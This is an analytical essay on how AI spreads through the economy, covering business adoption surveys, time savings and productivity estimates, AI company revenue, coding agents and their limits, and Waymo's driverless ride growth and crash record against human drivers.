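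Ramp's index is more than twice the Census figure even though it misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so Ramp's customers must be unusual. They have chosen a financial technology company to manage their spending, and are probably quicker to buy other software too. FRED Blog's statement that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI is therefore too broad. The index also gives a firm with one cheap subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions.

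Britain offers a cleaner comparison because many organisations have surveyed it at about the same time. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten staff used AI, as did 35% of those with ten or more. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports that about half of smaller firms used it in an online survey of 668 businesses by the British Chambers of Commerce. Among the British executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, the share was 71%. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports the highest figure, 88% of small businesses using AI regularly, from Intuit, which sells accounting software to such businesses. Differences in survey dates cannot plausibly explain a range from 28% to 88%. The two government surveys agree with each other, at 32% and 28 to 35%, and their organisers make the most effort to reach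 businesses with no interest in AI.

The ONS suggests that executives give higher figures because they consider the whole firm, while other surveys pick up use by particular workers or departments. But firms can also be unaware of their staff's AI use. In June 2026, 55% of British employees and self-employed people used AI for work or study, and some of the employees probably never told their employer.

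Even on the cautious figures, the share of American firms using AI rose about eight points in seven months, faster than the smartphone's rise from 35% to 68% of adults in four years. If large firms keep up their pace since February, half of them will be using AI by the middle of 2027, about four and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Mansfield's industrial innovations took an average of 7.8 years to reach that point, but they mostly required heavy equipment, so adopting one committed a firm to using it, whereas a firm can count as an AI adopter because one employee used it to edit a letter.

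### How much of the work

Firms that adopt AI tend to use it lightly. The ONS found that, among British adopters with ten or more staff, 10% used AI extensively and 15% had more than half of their employees using it in their daily work. Adopters used 1.4 kinds of AI technology on average in late 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than two thirds of executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for 1.5 hours on average, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

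The best measure of depth is the share of working time. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly Real-Time Population Survey, workers report how long they used generative AI at work in the past week and estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The first two rows below come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the third comes from Bick and colleagues.

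| | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The hypothetical company that used AI for 5% of its hours and gained 2.5% was thus not far from the real American economy.

These series only weakly support the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more. If each user's amount of use had stayed the same, growth in the number of users alone would have raised assisted hours from 4.1% to 5.7%, nearly three quarters of the increase. The exact split is uncertain because the first figure for users is from one quarter earlier than the first for hours saved. Bick and colleagues find that weekly hours among people who use AI at work have been flat since November 2024.

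Workers reported saving about a third of an hour for every hour they used AI in both late 2024 and mid-2026, although the models had become far more capable. One reason may be that people now use AI for harder work. The questionnaire may also hide some of the gain, because its top range is "more than 4" hours, so somebody who saves fifteen hours a week gives the same answer as somebody who saves five. The survey would therefore miss most of the gain if a small group of workers, most obviously software developers, began to save a great deal of time.

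To find out what people use AI for, Bick and colleagues showed each of about 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database. The workers marked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used AI. The highest rate of AI use for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. In four fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but more than 70% used it in only about one in six. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow".

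Their model connects these rates to output. The gain in productivity is

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is task $t$'s share of all work, $a_t$ the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and $g_t$ the gain in output when they do. Suppose analysing data for trends makes up 2% of all work and AI makes it 30% more productive. The survey puts the adoption rate for this task at 57.5%, so the national gain would be $0.02 \times 0.575 \times 0.3$, or about 0.35%. Large national gains need many tasks like this one.

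The published ranges of adoption rates imply that, for the average task, about 20% of the workers who do it use AI for it. If they used AI for the whole task, it would assist about 20% of working time. It assists 6.3%, so they seem to use it for roughly a third of the time these tasks take. If they used it throughout these tasks and it kept saving time at the current rate, the gain would rise from about 2% to about 7% without any new adopters. That estimate is generous, because people have presumably started with the parts that suit AI best, but it shows that much more depends on how fully existing users apply AI than on persuading the remaining firms to adopt it.

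### Who moves first

Public relations specialists, financial advisers and chief executives each have adoption rates of about 80%, close to that of programmers. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI, and clerical workers as a whole use it less than economists predicted by comparing their tasks with what AI can do. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face rules on privacy and compliance. Occupations that use more AI than predicted tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. Such workers can adopt AI as consumers do, whereas clerks mostly have to wait for their firm to change the system they work in.

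Some firms do buy AI centrally. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, tracks the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. The amount of text it produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had bought it by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, and these firms accounted for about half of the total increase. So use does grow after a firm signs up. This is consistent with the flat hours in the worker survey, because a person can get far more text out of a chatbot in the same hour, and firms that pay OpenAI are probably keener on AI than most.

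AI use sped up in early 2026 at every group of firms at once, regardless of when they had bought the product. If each firm were slowly learning to use AI, the groups would have sped up at different times. The timing fits a common cause better, such as improved models, which reach every firm at once in a way that improvements to factory motors never did.

Chatterji and colleagues compared American listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise with those that did not. The median buyer had 2,934 employees and revenue of about $2.3 billion, while the median non-buyer had 424 employees and $210 million. Companies that had spent more per employee on administration, marketing, research and software up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy, and this pattern mostly persists after allowing for size. This is what one would expect if AI needs complementary investment, but companies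 with many office workers may simply have more use for a chatbot. Some of the non-buyers will also have been using a rival's AI.

In the companies that bought it, use spread well beyond the technical departments. Six months after a typical purchase, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users. Early-career workers and trainees were only 7% of users, but each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. Chatterji and colleagues do not know how many employees each firm has in each role, so they cannot say which group is most likely to adopt it. Large firms also used it less per employee than small ones, which suggests that getting employees to use it is harder than buying it.

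Firms mostly apply AI to what they already do. In the ONS survey, about 60% of adopters used it to improve business operations, and far fewer used it to develop new products or enter new markets. This resembles the cotton mill that replaced water power with an electric motor but kept the same looms. The effects on jobs are correspondingly small. Of the firms using AI to improve operations, 63% reported no change in staff numbers, 6% a cut and 1% an increase.

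Ingham reports that 65% of firms that have not adopted AI gave the lack of a clear business case or a proven return as a reason. Griliches's corn farmers would have given the same answer, which implies that adoption will continue as the return becomes clearer. The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. The main obstacle for firms that use AI or plan to is limited skills or understanding of what to use it for, which held back 67% of adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt.

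### What executives and workers report

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or sales per employee at their firm over the past three years. In the British government survey, half of adopters reported a modest increase in productivity. Since 32% of firms had adopted AI, this half made up 16% of all firms, which is closer to the 11% of Yotzov and colleagues' executives who reported some effect on productivity.

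The executives' reports are harder to reconcile with those of workers, who believe they save 2.2% of all working hours. That is about 50 minutes per worker per week, or a little over two hours for each person who used AI that week. An executive could easily miss a saving of this size, because sales per employee can change by several percent in an ordinary year for reasons unrelated to AI. Workers may also spend the saved time on longer breaks, or on extra checking that customers don't pay for. Or they may be bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

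The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The employment cut would be about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Employees in the United States who were asked the same question expected AI to add jobs. The American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, but that is still only about 0.75 percentage points a year. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before the 2026 models came out, so they may expect more now.

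### Has AI raised national productivity?

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, judge that AI had only a small effect on national productivity growth as of June 2026, when they did most of their analysis. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think most of the acceleration has causes that predate generative AI. They still expect large and persistent effects later, because AI seems to meet all the criteria for a general-purpose technology.

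Official statistics could be missing part of AI's effect. The ONS notes that much of the AI in manufacturing, retail and hospitality is free software, which has no market price to record in national accounts, and that AI tools built in-house are also hard to record. These omissions apply to the AI itself, so if it helped a hotel serve more guests with the same staff, the figures would still include the extra guests.

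Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks productivity growth will remain disappointing. American output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but he prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are working. That measure grew 0.2% over the year.

His explanation is what he calls the verification tax. Computers made calculating and finding things faster, and people could rely on a spreadsheet's arithmetic. AI produces drafts that can look right but be wrong, so anyone accountable for the result has to check them, which requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. In one of his examples, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations that its own reviewers missed and the opposing lawyers found.

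Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to write a memo, and AI can draft it in 5. If she can check the draft in 25 minutes, she saves half an hour. If she has to redo the research to be sure of it, and that takes 60 minutes, she spends 5 minutes more than she would have without AI. A model that drafts instantly would save her only 5 more minutes in either case, so her saving depends almost entirely on how reliable the draft is and how quickly she can check it.

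Frey supports the argument with two experiments. In the first, a generative AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14% on average, with most of the gain going to novices. In the second, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI tools. He attributes the difference to checking the AI's output, which is easy for standard support questions and hard for complicated code. But the two groups also differed in experience, tools and familiarity with the work, so the experiments don't test his theory, though their results are consistent with it. The programmers used AI tools from early 2025, which are now very old by the field's standards.

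One reply is that respondents to the same survey of workers estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, so their answers should already allow for time spent checking. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, used the survey to look for effects in the wider economy. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, they estimated that AI saved 1.6% of work hours, which in a standard model of production makes productivity 1.3% higher than without AI. American productivity grew 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019. The difference adds up to nearly 2% over the later period, so AI could explain about two thirds of it.

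I would be cautious about that match, and so are

 the article's writers, who note that some of the saved time turns into leisure at work. Carollo and colleagues' dating of the pickup also leaves less room for AI than the match implies. And a worker's estimate covers only the checking that the worker does. When opposing lawyers find the invented citations, they bear the cost of the check, and no survey of the people who saved time would record it.

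Even at face value, the estimate implies slower gains from AI than from computers. A 1.3% gain in about two and a half years is roughly half a percentage point a year, and the latest figure of 2.2% of hours saved implies about the same pace. The computer surge added about 1.4 points a year.

The better reply is that Frey compares the first years of AI with the best years of computing. Four years after the IBM PC went on sale, economists could find no gain from computers. If workers' estimates are even half right, AI is ahead of where the PC was at the same age. Frey wants audit trails, clear standards of diligence, and courts and insurers that know how to treat AI's work, and he observes that institutions change more slowly than new models are released. This suggests a long diffusion lag, but it limits the eventual gain only if checking AI's work never becomes much cheaper.

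Evidence from the earliest and heaviest users could help settle the question, as it eventually did for computers. Chatterji and colleagues find that the listed companies using ChatGPT Enterprise most intensively have higher revenue and market value per employee than others, and the gap in market value remains clear among firms of similar size and industry. But buyers already had higher revenue per employee before they bought it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the strengths they already had. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years to see whether the heavy users pull further ahead.

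## Coding agents and the comparison with hiring a worker

Most firms use AI lightly, and software developers are the clearest exception. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks over many steps with little supervision. A developer describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs the automated tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The developer then checks the changes and decides whether to keep them.

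*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) begins its history of AI coding tools with autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. Next came agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs on a remote computer, work alone until they finish the task. According to METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits (saved bundles of related changes) on GitHub, a website where developers keep their projects, in February 2026.

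### Why software went first

Few of the obstacles that delayed electric motors exist in software. The work is already on a computer, so an agent can open the same files and run the same programs as the developer. Frey expects the work of checking AI's output to hold it back, but automatic tests reduce that work by catching many of an agent's mistakes. Developers can also reverse a commit, so a mistake they notice early is easy to undo.

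One developer can start using a coding agent alone, on a small task, much as Iowa's farmers first tried hybrid seed on part of their land. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that young start-ups and individual developers who follow AI closely take up a product like Claude Code many months before a large food company does. Amodei sells the product, but his account fits the survey finding that people with autonomy at work use AI more than economists predicted from their tasks.

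Software work also leaves more of what a newcomer needs to know in files than most other jobs do. Patel suggested that coding agents improved quickly because a project's code serves as a memory outside the model. A new employee may need six months to understand a large codebase, while an agent can read much of it at the start of each task.

### Revenue as a measure of diffusion

AI companies charge business customers largely by usage, so revenue reflects how much customers use AI as well as how many customers there are. Revenue is usually reported as annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales recent income up to a full year. The table combines Anthropic figures up to May 2026 from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* with later ones from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The growth rates are approximate because most of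 the early figures have no exact date.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Average growth per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | 25% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 20% |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 25% |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | 46% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 57% |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | 11% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

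Revenue grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. The fastest growth came in the spring, soon after use of ChatGPT Enterprise sped up among both existing and new customers. Better models are a likely cause of both.

The run rate is sensitive to a single good month because Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Accounting revenue is steadier, and it also shows growth slowing. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600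 million. Without them, growth would have been 52%, so revenue understates the growth in use when prices fall.

The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, roughly in line with the twelvefold rise in quarterly revenue. Thousands of new firms could have signed up, or existing small customers could have increased their spending past $100,000. Total revenue also does not show how much customers spend on coding. Claude Code brought in $2.5 billion of the $14 billion in February, but coding's share is larger because other companies' coding tools also run on Anthropic's models.

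Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blamed customers who did not increase their spending and the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

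The two companies also count revenue differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Counted that way, the two companies' revenues were about equal in September. Anthropic then added $10 billion in October while OpenAI's revenue did not grow, so their combined revenue kept rising. A developer who moves from Codex to Claude Code is still using coding agents, and the move takes an afternoon, whereas a factory owner who had bought direct-current motors was stuck with them for years. One company's sales are therefore a poor guide to whether diffusion has slowed.

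### Would a firm hire it?

AI has had much less effect outside coding, and people often explain this by saying that technologies take time to spread. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this explanation "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack. He builds on a question from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. Byrnes answers that they work out for themselves how to fit in, and that an AI with human-level abilities could do the same.

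Patel argues that such an AI would be easier to hire and onboard than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that has vetted one AI model can run as many copies as it likes. Firms routinely hire people despite these difficulties, so Patel concludes that they would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI models if the models could do the same work.

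Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every small task in every workplace. He has found the same limitation in his own use of AI. He rates models at about seven out of ten at picking clips from an interview transcript, but cannot coach them over several months as he would a human editor.

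Patel's argument persuasively explains why firms do not yet spend trillions on AI. Amodei accepted in the interview that no AI yet has the full abilities of a skilled worker. But Patel's conclusion does not extend to existing tools, which firms could be using far less than would be profitable. Amodei's comparison of start-ups with large companies is good evidence that they are. Claude Code is the same product for both and just as easy to install, so missing abilities cannot explain why large companies take many months longer to adopt it.

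He attributes the difference to work that a firm has to do however capable the model is. Lawyers review the contract, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to set it up for every user. Senior managers need convincing that the purchase is worth the money, and then have to persuade the managers below them. He gave the example of a company with 3,000 developers considering a $50 million purchase. That is nearly $17,000 per developer, so if each developer costs the company $200,000 a year, the tool covers its cost only if it makes them at least 8% more productive. Some large customers, though, are keen enough to shorten their usual purchasing procedures.

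Amodei thinks the lag will be short by historical standards. He guessed that AI systems as able as top experts might arrive within one to three years, and that the trillions in revenue could follow one or two years later, or at most five. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic buys less computing power than its hopes would justify. If it bought a trillion dollars' worth a year for late 2027 and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

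The comparison with hiring also leaves out the arrangements employers have long had for taking people on, such as standard contracts, payroll systems, references and a body of law on when an employee's actions commit the firm. Even with these in place, a skilled immigrant may have to wait to start work. A surgeon who moves abroad, for example, often has to requalify before she can operate. Many of these arrangements do not exist for AI agents. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share-offering documents that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the firm using it, and that insurance may not cover the resulting liabilities.

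Copying a vetted model is also less of an advantage than it looks, because all the copies may make the same mistake, whereas employees make different ones. The vetting covers only one version, so firms that want the best model have to repeat some of it several times a year.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how organisations use AI, stresses a different obstacle: much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. Nobody has recorded which customers get exceptions or which approval step everyone skips, so reading every file does not show an AI how the work is done. This undercuts Patel's claim that an AI could learn a company from its messages and documents. But new employees face the same lack of documents and get by through asking colleagues and watching what happens, so Patel could fairly reply that a model unable to do this lacks an ability. Firms can partly compensate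 by writing down more of what they know, but this complementary investment takes time. If models learn to pick up unwritten knowledge as people do, most of it becomes unnecessary.

### From $10 billion to $50 trillion

Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, smaller than what knowledge workers earn. In the interview, he put total wages at more than $50 trillion a year. The gap was already smaller than he estimated, because Anthropic's revenue alone was approaching $10 billion, a 5,000th of $50 trillion.

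If revenue multiplies by $g$ each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor $R$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

Growing 5,000-fold takes 3.7 years at tenfold a year and 7.8 years at threefold. Anthropic's more recent figures shorten both times:

| Starting point and target | Growth needed | At tenfold a year | At fivefold | At threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 trillion | 5,000-fold | 3.7 years | 5.3 years | 7.8 years |
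| $81 billion to $50 trillion | 617-fold | 2.8 years | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |
| $81 billion to $5 trillion | 62-fold | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |

October's monthly growth of 14% equals slightly less than fivefold growth a year. The last row shows the case where AI does the work for a tenth of the wage. AI companies could then take over every paid job in the world and earn only $5 trillion.

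The formula assumes constant growth, but growth on an S-curve slows over time. Amodei expected growth to start slowing during 2026, and Anthropic has warned investors that it will slow, possibly sharply. The target is also a ceiling that AI revenue may never approach, because most wages pay for work that today's models cannot do, including nearly all physical work. The table is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the growth rate. Starting from the same current level, revenue would reach $50 trillion about three years later with threefold growth than with tenfold growth.

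In December 2025, Patel forecast that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated knowledge work. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue running at about $130 billion a year, well ahead of his schedule. This shows that AI can bring in a lot of revenue without being able to replace a worker. It does not refute his view of what models lack, since he had made an exception for coding.

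### How much developers gain

Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, but they could be wrong about what they get. In the best-known test, which Frey cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. METR ran it in the first half of 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The participants had felt faster, as Patel pointed out to Amodei, so developers' own impressions are weak evidence.

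METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable, and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One participant avoided any task that would take him twenty hours but an agent only two. Others ran several agents at once and could not work out how long each task had taken.

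The difficulty is a sign of diffusion. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to go without the technology, and by late 2025 many experienced developers were unwilling to, even at $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first study, so the lower rate probably put some people off as well.

Other methods give much higher figures. METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate that seven of its own technical staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster in January 2026, and treats this as an upper limit. Such estimates cover only the tasks people give to AI, which include some they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends one hour with an agent building an interactive chart that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. If the chart was worth only three hours of her time, she would never have made it herself, and her gain is two hours instead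 of 19. Epoch AI makes the same point about its estimates of how long engineers would have taken to produce Codex's output. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much value AI adds to their work as well as how much it speeds them up, though their answers are self-reports.

Demirer and colleagues count what developers produce instead of relying on self-reports. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub users, used Microsoft's records to see when each began using an AI tool, and compared each one with a similar user from a year earlier. A developer might adopt an agent just as a busy project begins, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To guard against this, the researchers matched users on their activity in the previous 12 weeks and ran the same test on coding tools without AI.

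| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before adoption = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (finished changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards something people can use. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that agents produce code faster than people can review it, combine it and decide what to publish. In their model each stage combines the material coming in, $X$, with human effort, $H$. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If both count equally and both start at 1, the output of a stage is

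$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling $X$ raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is the most that extra code alone can achieve. But if the firm also doubles how much people can review, the tenfold increase in code raises output to 2.5 times its old level. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why a company could buy excellent coding agents and see little change until it reorganised the work around them. Factories that installed electric motors but kept their old line shafts had the same problem.

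The extra releases may not be reaching many users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in three of four large marketplaces, but use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefit could be larger, and its data predate the models of late 2026. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. That is far below the staff time savings METR measured, even though he had a commercial reason to give a higher number.

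### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Some forecasters expect capable AI to remove the lag. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a firm like a new colleague, without the special software and redesigned procedures that weaker models need. Firms might barely have begun to use the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, so its economic effect could come suddenly. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI progress could accelerate, has similarly argued that AI could do much of the work of deploying AI.

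Coding agents already do a little of this, since software is a large part of the complementary investment a firm needs. Suppose a bank takes 12 months to bring agents into its lending department, spending six months connecting them to old systems, then three on legal review and three on security checks. Coding agents that finish the software in one month cut the total to seven months, but even if they finished it instantly, the review and checks would still take six. Amodei similarly observed that a model can rewrite an old program that blocks a new tool, but somebody has to notice the problem and tell the model to do it.

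Getting below six months would require AI to shorten the reviews as well. It could draft the legal analysis and run many of the security tests, and a bank that trusted the results might need only a few weeks. Whether the bank can trust them depends on how reliable the agents are and who is responsible for mistakes. If the bank's own staff have to check everything, the reviews will go only as fast as people can read. Anthropic has warned its investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with its agents.

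## Driverless cars and other uses where errors injure people

A car crash can't be undone the way a coding agent's mistakes usually can, and software that drives has spread far more slowly than software that writes code. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Members of the public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel 25 years later.

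### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert without a driver. The best entrant got a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course a year later. Google began a driverless car project in 2009 with engineers from those teams, and it became the company Waymo in 2016.

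Most of the time since then has gone into handling rare situations. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car that could handle 99.9% of its miles would need rescuing once every 1,000 miles. Engineers cannot list in advance everything that happens once in 100,000 miles, so they have to discover it by driving a great deal. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot to wait for passengers and honked at one another in the middle of the night, a problem that no single test car could have revealed.

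Waymo also has remote staff who help when its cars cannot handle a situation. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses filings with the California Public Utilities Commission to show that these staff helped the cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Remote help let the service open before the cars could handle every situation themselves.

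The first public service opened in 2020 in part of the Phoenix area, where the streets are wide and it seldom rains. Waymo maps a city's streets in detail before it opens there, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. San Francisco and Los Angeles followed by the end of 2024. Expansion then sped up, and Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on a single day, 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Breeders likewise had to adapt hybrid corn region by region.

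Permits limit how fast driverless cars spread in some places but not in others. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, many more than the company then served, and Waymo said it would move into them gradually.

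The number of rides is easier to track than the number of cars. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which added that at this rate Waymo could reach a million by early 2026. Waymo did not reach a million by then, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) puts the figure in mid-November 2026 at more than half a million. Weekly rides had grown 25-fold in 23 months and then roughly doubled in the next 19.

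The number of cars explains some of the slowdown, since each can give only so many rides a day. Waymo keeps the size of its fleet secret, but Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March and 271 million by the end of June, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in three months. If each covers 150 miles a day, the fleet is about 3,700 cars. But a shortage of cars does not explain the slowdown in California in the third quarter of 2026, when Waymo drove 18% more miles than in the second quarter and gave 3% fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for almost half of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that cars were driving around in areas Waymo was preparing to open.

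Liability gives a company reason to be more careful than an individual driver. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year on these streets would have an injury crash about once in 20 years. At the same rate, a company whose cars drive 50 million miles a quarter would have nearly 190 such crashes in that quarter, and the injured people could all sue the same company.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

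Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash numbers below are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
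| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Much of the gain comes at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 or so that human drivers would have had. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the same reduction when Waymo had driven only 56.7 million miles.

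The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, and Waymo makes two adjustments to them. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Critics also point out that a robotaxi with nobody in it cannot injure a passenger. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* gives Waymo's reply, that an empty car can still injure people outside it and that its airbags open even with nobody inside. This is fairly convincing because the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction as the injury figures. Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 Waymo crashes per million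 miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars almost certainly crash much less often than human drivers on city streets, though the exact margin is debatable.

But Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison is no evidence about freeway driving.

### The freeway ban

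Waymo's cars had driven on California's highways for years before the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It suspended these rides in the spring of 2026 over safety problems and gradually resumed them from the end of July. Hubbard's figures suggest that the interruption had little effect on ridership. California rides in July and August were about 13% below April's peak, and September set a record.

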